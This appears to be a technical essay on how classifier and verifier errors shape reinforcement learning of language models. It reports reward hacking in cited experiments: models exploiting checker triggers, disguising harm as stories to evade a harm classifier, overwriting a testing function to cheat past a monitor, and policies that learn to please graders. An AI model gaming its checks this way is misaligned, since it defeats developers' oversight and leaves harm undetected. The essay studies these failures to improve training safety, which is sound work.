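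Kotte tested the method on tasks with clear right answers, such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions, not on harm. At strict targets, the most powerful version certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 such cases. A developer who trains the model further after setting the threshold risks the same kind of failure, because the labelled responses came from the model before that training.

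## How classifier errors change the training update

Training averages a classifier's verdicts over many responses, so some errors cancel out and others add up.

### Random errors weaken the update

Take a simple policy gradient that gives every flagged response a penalty of 1 and makes no comparison within groups. Let z be 1 if a response is truly harmful and 0 if it is harmless. If the classifier's errors are random, the expected penalty is α for a harmless response and 1 − β for a harmful one, or

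α + J·z

The update moves the parameters against the average of (penalty × ∇ log π(y | x)), which splits into two parts:

α × average of ∇ log π(y | x) + J × average of [ z × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The α term is zero because the average of ∇ log π(y | x) is zero. The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total amount. The remaining term is J times the update that perfect labels would give.

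With α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, the average update therefore points in the right direction but is only 70% as large.

Classifier errors degrade individual updates more than the average update, because they shrink the signal but leave the random variation between samples about the same. If the classifier flags about half the responses, training needs roughly 1/J² times as many responses to get as clear a signal as an error-free classifier would give. That is about twice as many at J = 0.7 and 11 times as many at J = 0.3.

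*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves the same scaling for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

### "Rate, not fate"

Rad and colleagues ask whether random errors only slow training down or also change where it ends up. They treat a policy as a set of probabilities on good and bad responses to one prompt, and derive how the bad share changes under GRPO. With harmful responses as the bad ones, h as their share and m as the flag rate, the simplest version of their equation is

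rate of change of h = −η × J / √(m(1 − m)) × [h(1 − h)]²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, harm falls towards zero. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with perfect labels.
- If J is 0, the verdicts push the policy in no particular direction, and it drifts with the luck of sampling.
- If J is below 0, harm rises until the policy writes almost nothing else.

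Rad and colleagues sum up the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": errors change the speed and leave the destination alone.

This assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is good or bad, and that each update is small and uses fresh responses from the current policy. (With small updates, GRPO's usual cap on how far one step can change a response's probability makes little difference.) It also assumes that the policy writes a harmless response to the prompt at least occasionally, because training can only reinforce responses the policy produces.

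The equation also applies to each prompt separately, so J can be high on average but negative on important prompts. Suppose a classifier has J = 0.75 on 95% of prompts. The other 5% are questions about overdoses, where it flags 60% of the proper answers because they name doses, and passes 65% of the harmful ones because they are worded like advice to a worried friend. J is −0.25 on those questions. Average J is still 0.70, but training makes the policy worse on overdose questions.

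A KL penalty breaks "rate, not fate" as well. It pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and a weaker reward signal loses more ground to that pull. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the point where the two forces balance. In the notation used here, it satisfies

odds of a harmless response = starting odds × exp( J / (κ√(m(1 − m))) )

Suppose half the starting policy's responses to a prompt are harmful, and take the classifier with α = 0.10 and β = 0.20:

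| KL weight κ | Harm at the end, perfect labels | Harm at the end, this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | 15% |
| 0.5 | about 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | about 0% | less than 0.001% |

Training for longer would not lower the 15%. But the effect shrinks quickly as the penalty weakens, and it would be negligible at a weight like DeepSeek's 0.001.

In practice, training also stops long before it reaches any limit. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap caused by a faulty checker persisted even with much more computing power. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore expect random errors to make the final model worse, even if the theory is right about the long run.

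### What dividing by the group's spread adds

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and classifier errors change that number too. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the expected GRPO update is the clean one multiplied by

J × √(h(1 − h)) / √(m(1 − m))

The square roots are the standard deviations of the true labels and of the classifier's verdicts. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, this gives:

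| Share of responses that are harmful | Size of the update, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.23 |

Once harm is rare, most of the classifier's flags are false alarms. These keep the standard deviation of the rewards high, so a truly harmful response is penalized less than it should be.

False alarms slow the removal of the last few harmful responses. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, harm eventually falls in proportion to 1/t if the classifier raises false alarms and 1/t² if it never does, where t is the number of training steps. Late in training, cutting harm by another factor of ten therefore requires a run ten times as long with false alarms and about three times as long without them.

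Two classifiers with the same J can therefore train a policy at different speeds. Suppose one only raises false alarms (α = 0.7, β = 0) and the other only misses harm (α = 0, β = 0.7), so that J is 0.3 for both. If 90% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, the average advantage of a harmless response over a harmful one is 1.76 with the first classifier and 0.68 with the second. If 10% are harmful, the two values swap. Missed harm thus slows learning more when the policy is mostly harmful, and false alarms slow it more when the policy is mostly safe. This fits Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, in which most answers were wrong at the start and accepting bad answers hurt training more than rejecting good ones.

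### One missed harm in a group of eight

These formulas describe averages over large groups. In a small group, a single error can determine the whole update.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt and all eight are harmful. With correct labels, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the prompt has no effect on training. Now suppose the classifier misses one. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The missed response gets an advantage of

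(1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65

and each of the others gets −0.38. The update now makes one harmful response more likely at the expense of seven others. A filter that discards prompts with uniform verdicts, like the Qwen team's, would have dropped this prompt if the labels had been correct. The error keeps it in.

This isn't a rare event. With a miss rate of 10%, 57% of all-harmful groups of eight contain at least one miss.

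Dividing by the standard deviation gives a miss more weight when it is the only response in its group to pass. A single pass among G responses gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which grows with the size of the group, from 2.6 for a group of 8 to 3.9 for 16 and 7.9 for 64. When four of eight responses pass, each pass gets an advantage of only 1. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would give a lone miss in a group of eight an advantage of 0.875, and the advantage would stay below 1 in larger groups.

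Some methods give rare successes even more weight than GRPO does. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project by Budianu and Bejar, examines a method that weights each success by the number of failures in the group divided by the number of successes. If a wrongly accepted answer is the only success in a group of eight, it gets a weight of 7. The method is designed to learn as much as possible from rare successes on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer does the most damage.

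The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If all eight responses are harmless and the classifier flags one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. Groups like this become common late in training, when the policy is mostly safe.

### Why random misses cancel and systematic ones build up

Whether a +2.65 matters in the long run depends on which response gets it next time.

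If misses are random, the classifier is equally likely to miss any harmful response to the prompt. A step-by-step guide gets an advantage of +2.65 in one group, when the classifier misses it, and −0.38 in each of the next seven or so. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so each kind of response also averages zero over many all-harmful groups. The updates add noise but don't favour one kind of harmful response over another.

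Suppose that 5% of the harmful responses are short stories, and that the classifier passes every story and flags all the other harmful responses. Its miss rate is the same as that of a classifier that misses 5% of harmful responses at random. But each time a story appears in a group of eight harmful responses, its advantage is positive, averaging about +2.35. The advantage is 2.65 when the group contains one story and smaller when it contains more. Training therefore makes stories more common, so they appear in more groups and are reinforced more often.

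Training can reinforce a trick that fools the classifier only some of the time. A kind of response becomes more likely while its pass rate is above the average for the prompt, and less likely once it is below. Suppose the trick is to write a story, and stories pass half the time while harmless answers pass 90% of the time. Early in training, when nearly all other responses fail, both become more common. As harmless answers take over, the average pass rate rises above 50% and stories become less common. This is probably why the policy stopped exploiting a trigger phrase when Egashira and colleagues made it work only half the time.

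A story that always passes the classifier never gets a below-average reward. On average, it even gets a higher reward than a harmless answer, which loses its reward to a false alarm 10% of the time. False alarms therefore increase the incentive to fool the classifier reliably.

J does not reflect any of this. A classifier that misses harmful content only in stories can have a J of 0.9 at the start of training and still steer the policy towards writing harmful stories. Rad and colleagues analysed random errors, but Gupta and Joshi note that no equivalent analysis exists for errors the policy can exploit.

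### How errors move the Lagrange multiplier

When a developer puts a limit on harm, classifier errors also affect λ, the weight on the harm penalty. With a cost of 1 for each flagged response and a limit of d on the flag rate, the rule for λ becomes

λ ← λ + step size × (α + J·h − d)

False alarms raise α, which increases λ, while missed harms lower J, which decreases λ. λ stops changing when true harm reaches (d − α)/J, if the policy can reach that level.

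Suppose α is 4% and the limit is 2%, so even a harmless policy measures two percentage points over the limit. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.002 at every update. If it starts at 1, it reaches 3 after 1,000 updates and 21 after 10,000.

Dai and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the update from growing with λ. Helpfulness then gets 1/(1 + λ) of the total weight. In this example, its share falls from 50% to 25% and then to less than 5%, although there was no harm to remove.

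The effect of false alarms on the policy depends on which answers the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose it wrongly flags only answers that mention drug doses, which make up 4% of the policy's responses. A precise answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and gets flagged, while a vague one has a helpfulness of 0.5 and passes. Once the penalty λ exceeds 0.4, the vague answer scores higher, and the policy starts replacing precise answers with vague ones. When it has replaced half of them, the flag rate is 2% and λ stops rising.

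If the classifier instead flags a random 4% of all harmless answers but never flags a refusal, the policy has to refuse half of all harmless requests to cut the flag rate from 4% to 2%. With the same helpfulness scores for answers and refusals, refusing gives a higher average reward only once 0.04 × λ exceeds 0.4, which means λ must exceed 10. The developer would see λ climb for thousands of updates with little effect, and then see refusals rise sharply.

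If refusals also trigger false alarms 4% of the time, no policy can meet the limit. The theory behind Lagrange multipliers usually assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this condition to show that λ can be chosen from a bounded range without changing the problem. If no policy meets the limit, there may be no right value of λ, and a cap would only stop its rise at a number the developer picked.

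*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a milder version of the problem. If a policy takes a long time to learn to satisfy a constraint, the multiplier can grow large enough to destabilise training. To prevent this, the paper rescales the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main objective add up to 1. This bounds the size of the updates, but if the limit is impossible to meet, the weight on the main objective would still shrink towards zero.

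When the classifier misses a harmful response, that response escapes the penalty. The miss also lowers the measured average harm, which reduces the penalty weight λ and so weakens the penalty on harmful responses that the classifier does catch.

Suppose the limit on flagged responses is 5% and false alarms account for about 1% of responses. The policy starts at the limit, with another 4% of responses harmful and flagged, and 1% harmful and missed. It then learns to rewrite half of the flagged harm as stories that the classifier doesn't flag. The flag rate drops to 3%, so λ falls, and openly harmful answers become worthwhile again wherever they score well on helpfulness. If they return to 4% of responses, the flag rate is back at 5% and λ stops changing. True harm has then risen from 5% to 7%, because the disguised 2% is still harmful and the lower λ led to another 2% of openly harmful responses.

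The moving average that Dai and colleagues and *Safe RLHF-V* use to set λ smooths out random errors from batch to batch, but it does not correct a steady bias.

### Combining λ with group normalisation

A developer who uses GRPO with a limit on harm has to decide when to combine the helpfulness reward with the harm cost. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) compares two orders. The developer can subtract λ times the cost from each response's reward and then standardise the result within the group, or standardise reward and cost separately and then combine them.

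The order in which the developer combines and normalizes the scores affects how much damage a false alarm does. Suppose the classifier flags one of eight harmless responses whose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the developer combines the scores before normalizing, with λ = 1, the flag raises the group's standard deviation to about 0.35. Being 0.1 more helpful than average then adds 0.29 to a response's advantage, compared with 1.0 without the flag. At λ = 5, it adds only 0.06, so the false alarm nearly eliminates the group's training signal about helpfulness.

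Standardising helpfulness and cost separately stops the cost from affecting the scale of the helpfulness signal. Girgis and colleagues found that this made λ behave better and kept the policy closer to its limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. None of these tests used a harm classifier, however. Separate standardising also has a drawback when the cost is unreliable, because a lone flag in a group of eight always gets a standardised cost of 2.65, which λ then multiplies, whether the flag is a real harm or a false alarm.

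### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If random errors shrink the update by a known amount, it should be possible to undo the shrinkage. The backward correction does this by changing the rewards. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, it replaces each reward r with

(r − β) / J

With α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, a pass now earns a reward of 1.14 and a flag earns −0.29. A harmless response passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. A harmful one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect classifier would give.

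Correcting the rewards adds variance. The corrected rewards for a pass and a flag differ by 1/J, which is 1.4 here but 10 when J is 0.1, so a poor classifier produces very noisy corrected rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a backward correction and a forward one. The forward correction needs only the rate at which the checker rejects good answers, which corresponds to α. Giving each passed response a weight of α and each flagged response a weight of −(1 − α) makes the update point in the right direction. A harmless response then averages (1 − α) × α − α × (1 − α) = 0, and a harmful one averages −J, so on average the update makes harmful responses less likely and leaves harmless ones alone. The update is still J times the size it would be with clean labels, but this method avoids the extra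 variance that comes from dividing by J.

α is also easier to estimate than β. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues sent about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected to a small language model, to see how many were in fact correct. To measure β for a harm classifier, someone would have to search for harm among the responses that it passed, which are usually far more numerous.

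Standard GRPO cancels the backward correction. The correction subtracts β from every reward and divides by J, and standardising the rewards within a group removes any such shift or rescaling. For a group with three passes and five flags, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77 with or without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the denominator. They take the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part that classifier errors would produce, and divide by the square root of what is left. For a large group with 30% harm, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.437. Errors account for 0.227 of that, which leaves 0.21, the true variance of the labels (0.3 × 0.7).

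This estimate can be badly wrong in small groups. If the classifier misses one of eight harmful responses, the estimated variance is −0.09. A variance can't be negative, so the algorithm substitutes a small positive number. If that number were 0.01, the missed response would get an advantage of 12.5 instead of 2.65. The true variance in such a group is zero, so we should expect estimates near or below zero. Normalizing by them enlarges the update that should be reduced most.

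### How well the corrections worked

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their method with three reward models that grade mathematics or code. They estimated each model's error rates on labelled examples, then trained two small language models with and without the correction. These are the results for Dr. GRPO:

| Task | Language model | Reward model | Estimated J | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
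|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

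Accuracy improved in every case, by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

It's less clear that the improvement came from removing the effect of errors. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the β in the correction cancels and only the division by J remains. These tests used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so dividing by J is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the KL weight by J. A developer could make both changes without measuring any error rates. In a test with artificial errors, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, well above the 65.7% it reached with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that the original settings weren't the best for this model, and the correction happened to improve them.

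AceMath-7B-RM has the higher estimated J in the table, but both language models did worse with it. They should have done better if errors were random and the estimates were right. The estimates may be off because the researchers made half of their labelled examples by altering numbers in correct solutions, and a reward model may score those differently from a policy's own mistakes.

With standard GRPO and the adjusted denominator, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. The researchers also ran the backward correction on its own. It should have no effect under GRPO, but it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with one reward model and raised it by 0.8 points with the other. If differences of that size can arise by chance, gains of less than three points are weak evidence of a real improvement.

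Cai and colleagues' results are similar. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when a checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### When errors depend on the response

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on errors that were not random. They replaced half the answer key for a set of mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model had produced, and gave the correction the true error rates. The correction did not consistently outperform ordinary GRPO.

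The correction was also tested on a real dataset of database queries, where 62% of a sample of 600 items were found to contain mistakes. Models trained on the faulty sample with the correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on a repaired version. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

Calculating J separately for each problem explains the failure. J is close to 1 where the answer key is right, because the checker is nearly perfect on those problems. Where the key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative. Because the correction uses one error rate for the whole dataset, it can make the updates larger or smaller but can't reverse the ones that point in the wrong direction.

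The same thing would happen with a harm classifier that misses only stories. Suppose stories make up 20% of harmful responses, so β is 0.20, and α is 0.10. The backward correction gives every harmful story a reward of 1.14, when the right value is 0, and every other harmful response a reward of −0.29. This widens the gap between their rewards from 1 to 1.43, so in a plain policy gradient the correction speeds up the drift towards stories.

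Separate error rates for stories wouldn't help either. If the classifier passes every story, harmful or not, then J for stories is zero, and the correction divides by J. Distinguishing harmful stories from harmless ones requires information beyond the classifier's verdicts, such as a human label or a different classifier's verdict. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested the forward or backward correction against an error the policy could exploit.

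## Experiments that add known errors to the reward

The most direct way to test these predictions is to start with a nearly perfect checker and add errors to it. Researchers train one model on correct rewards and others on rewards with errors of a chosen kind and rate. They then score every model with the original checker and compare that score with the reward the model received in training.

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics or code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run it against tests. Programs can rarely check for harm this way. No program can settle whether a chemistry answer gives dangerous help, for example, and people often disagree on such questions. Crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF project disagreed about a third of the time. The evidence below is therefore about right and wrong answers, where accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing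 harm and rejecting a right one corresponds to a false alarm.

### Random errors in code training

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They took the true verdicts from unit tests, which run a program and check its output, and flipped some of them at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, and used no KL penalty. They repeated every setting five times and measured how many of 594 new problems the model solved at the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

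| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was positive. With J = 0.7 it made 73% of the gain it made with correct rewards, and with J = 0.3 it made 40% or 23%, depending on the direction of the errors. These results are roughly what we would expect if errors slowed learning. But none of the models trained on faulty rewards caught up within two passes, so the experiment doesn't show that they eventually would, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

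The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than expected for such a small negative value. One possible reason is that the model's answers grew longer as they got worse. Answers over the length limit scored zero even if they were right, which would have pushed J down further.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, make a stronger case for tolerating errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share that a program passes. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to swap passes and failures in the test results for all 16 responses.

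These are the average scores on 90 other problems late in training, from three to six runs per setting. The model scored 0.487 before training.

| Groups reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

Reversing a fifth of the groups lowered the score by only 0.6 percentage points, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Results were similar on graduate-level science questions, where the score was 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed and 0.600 with correct rewards, but each setting was run only once.

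This tolerance depends heavily on the errors reversing whole groups. A reversal multiplies every advantage in the group by −1, so if a fifth of groups are reversed, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its normal size. If all 16 responses should get the same score, a reversal still gives them equal scores, so the group has no effect on training.

Errors in individual verdicts can create a difference between responses where there is none, for example when a classifier misses the harm in just one of eight harmful responses. The final score was 0.884 with correct rewards. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.883 when the researchers reversed the results for whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed those for individual responses, and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results. The two settings with individual errors had only two runs each, but their loss of two or three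 points is probably a better guide to the effect of a harm classifier's random errors than the headline figure, because a classifier that gets one response wrong doesn't usually get every other response to the prompt wrong too.

Plesner and colleagues also tested real judges by having a language model predict whether each program would pass, instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's final score was 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The smaller judge's result was much worse than that of reversing 40% of groups at random.

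Both judges recognised more than 90% of true passes, but the smaller one accepted more failures. The researchers ran each judge once and did not identify a particular trick the policy used, so the cause is uncertain. Still, judge scores rose while true scores fell, as one would expect if the policy was learning to exploit the judge's errors.

Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately, but their experiments can't show whether accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting correct ones, because swapping the two rates in their design leaves the updates essentially unchanged. Rad and colleagues tested two settings at J = 0.3, with five runs each, and their results are better evidence that accepting wrong answers is worse, at least when most answers are wrong at the start.

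### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors as well as random ones. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used new questions, with four responses per question. A program determined the true score by comparing each response with the correct answer.

The researchers then changed the checker in various ways. One version accepted any response that contained the word "python", even if its answer was wrong. Another accepted answers within 10% of the correct one. A third rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting. The table gives the share of new questions that each model answered correctly after training.

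| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
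| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the three kinds of bad outcome delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the true score rises more slowly but ends up close to the score reached with a perfect checker. Random errors generally caused delays. Rejecting formatted answers also caused a delay, because the models stopped using the formatting and then learned normally.

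In a plateau, the true score rises and then levels off. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every response earned the full reward by about step 50. All the advantages were then close to zero, so training did little to make the models more precise.

In a collapse, the true score falls. Models trained with the "python" trigger wrote something that looked like Python code, followed it with a made-up output, and gave that output as the answer. The checker accepted these responses, so training reinforced guessing and the models lost the ability to do the arithmetic. Models trained with the "Certainly" trigger put the word at the start and then worked through the problem, which did much less damage.

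The 85.6% and 0.6% in the table are the scores of two copies of Qwen trained with different checkers. The second copy scored 20.6% before training. The pattern held across three random seeds and also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Policies readily learn to avoid false alarms, as an extreme case shows. The researchers had the checker reject every answer in English, right or wrong. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models still learned arithmetic, so the false alarms only delayed improvement in the true score. But an English speaker would have found either model much less useful. Similarly, a policy in harm training could avoid false alarms by leaving out drug doses and still score well on a measure that counts only harm.

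### Why the starting error rate did not predict the outcome

A checker that accepts answers up to 10% above the right one makes strictly fewer errors than a checker that accepts answers up to 10% above or below it. But Egashira and colleagues found that checkers with one-sided errors produced worse models than those with two-sided errors, especially with OLMo. A likely reason is that one-sided errors reward the policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

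To explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, the researchers use a quantity called conditional advantage. It measures whether responses that contain the trigger tend to be better or worse than other responses to the same question:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain trigger t

Here A* is the group-relative advantage calculated with the perfect checker. Suppose one of four responses is right. Its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. The conditional advantage of a phrase is then +0.58 if it appears in the right response and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong ones.

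The researchers tested this with 51 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. They trained a separate model for each phrase, with a checker that accepted any response containing it. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
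| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common but had very different effects. "To the result" belongs to a sensible way of adding numbers, so the model that overused it could still do most of the sums. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model learned to repeat the prompt and never answer. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in wrong answers, but it was less common, and the model stopped using it.

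J would have been a poor predictor of the training results here. About 84% of OLMo's responses were wrong before training. Even if every response containing "reason step by" was wrong, the checker would have accepted only about 15% of wrong answers at the start, so its J was at least 0.85. The model trained with it ended at 2%. Another checker, which accepted half of all wrong answers at random, had a J of 0.5, but the model trained with it reached 87.4%.

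The model stopped using "let me verify" even though the checker always rewarded it. Rad and colleagues' equations suggest why. When several kinds of response earn the full reward, training reinforces the most common kind most often, and it tends to displace the others. Right answers were more common than "let me verify" at the start, so they may have displaced it. If so, a rare trick is less dangerous when the policy already has a common, legitimate way to earn the reward.

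The same error can affect models differently. A chat-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect. Accepting near misses only held back the two base models, but it made the chat-tuned model collapse at most of the tolerances the researchers tried. They suspect that this model could already get close to the right answers, so the reward didn't push it to improve.

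When the researchers used the perfect checker at every tenth step, most of the plateaus became delays, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the model kept the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers. For harm, the closest thing to a perfect checker is careful human labelling, and nobody could label half the responses in a run that generates 100 million.

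### Natural errors that did not spread

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers, so their experiments can't show how often real checkers have such weaknesses. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in the MBPP tests. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. When Zhang sampled programs from an untrained model, 15% of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

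Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, with either the original or the extended tests as the reward, and ran each version five times for 400 steps. The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems (90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher). The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests stayed at about 15% throughout, and it did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either.

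These errors were persistent, since the tests accepted the same wrong program every time. But the wrong programs looked like ordinary mistakes, and untrained models already made the same ones. Wrong programs that passed the tests also got the same reward as correct ones, so training didn't favour the wrong ones when both appeared in a group. The gaps in the tests also differed between problems, so a mistake that passes on one problem usually won't help on another, whereas "python" worked on every sum.

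There are two reasons not to be too reassured. First, only about half of the programs that failed the extended tests were wrong, and many of the others failed because of faults in those tests. Second, the models didn't learn much. Their scores on new MBPP problems rose by less than three points with either set of tests, while Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model quadrupled its score with a perfect checker. Training that had so little effect on scores may also have been too weak to amplify bad behaviour.

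Zhang predicted where the errors would occur by sampling 16 programs per problem before training. On problems where this check found a gap, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2% on the rest. A similar audit of a harm classifier could find prompts on which it often misses harm. But the prediction worked here because the policy kept making much the same mistakes, so it would be less useful if training taught the policy a new way to pass.

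### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

In the experiments described so far, a single checker supplied the whole reward. Training to reduce harm often combines a model that rewards helpfulness with a classifier that detects harm. An experiment with Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems has a similar structure.

The model earned 3 points for passing a problem's tests and 0.5 points for formatting its code correctly. The researchers left a loophole that let the model replace the real testing function with one it wrote itself. It cheated in 0.09% of responses before training and in 79% afterwards. The researchers then added a monitor that flagged cheating. They compared subtracting 3 points from flagged responses with discarding those responses so that they had no effect on the update.

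With a perfect monitor, discarding flagged responses and penalizing them both almost eliminated cheating without hurting the model's coding. The researchers then flipped some of the monitor's verdicts to reduce its accuracy to 90% or 70%, and also tried two real monitors. Penalties were better at preventing cheating. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that discarded responses and one that used penalties. But penalties did slightly more damage to coding, because the model lost points for honest solutions that the monitor flagged.

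Discarding a flagged response removes the reward for cheating but adds no penalty. Any cheating that the monitor misses still earns the full reward. In one run, the monitor flagged so many responses that few were left in each batch, and the missed cheating dominated the updates.

A penalty can also be too small. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of cheating. A cheating response earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if not, so the average is

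0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that fails the tests earns 0.5, so cheating is still worthwhile on problems that the model can't solve. To remove that incentive, the penalty P must satisfy 3.5 − 0.9P < 0.5, so P must be larger than 3.33. More generally, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the monitor's detection rate. The same calculation applies to a helpfulness reward with a harm penalty, but a larger penalty also means that each false alarm takes away more reward, and no penalty deters a kind of harm that the classifier never catches.

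The monitor's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much cheating remained. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right about 80% of the time during training, yet models trained with penalties based on its verdicts did not cheat. The monitor with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random was more accurate, but one of its three penalty runs ended with a lot of cheating. An LLM judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection but made coding performance considerably worse. These comparisons are only suggestive because each setting had three runs and results differed widely between runs.

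### Learning to please the grader

So far, policies have found errors by trial and error. A policy that had learned to pursue its grader's approval might exploit an error more quickly, by working out what the grader would accept. Such a policy is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right behavior, it behaves like a policy that has learned the intended goal.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model is trying to please its grader or to do what users or developers want by changing what the model believes. If a model learns that its grader prefers one style of Python code and starts to use that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that users like the style too. The researchers therefore trained models on synthetic documents in which the grader wanted one thing and users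 or developers wanted another, then checked which preference the models followed.

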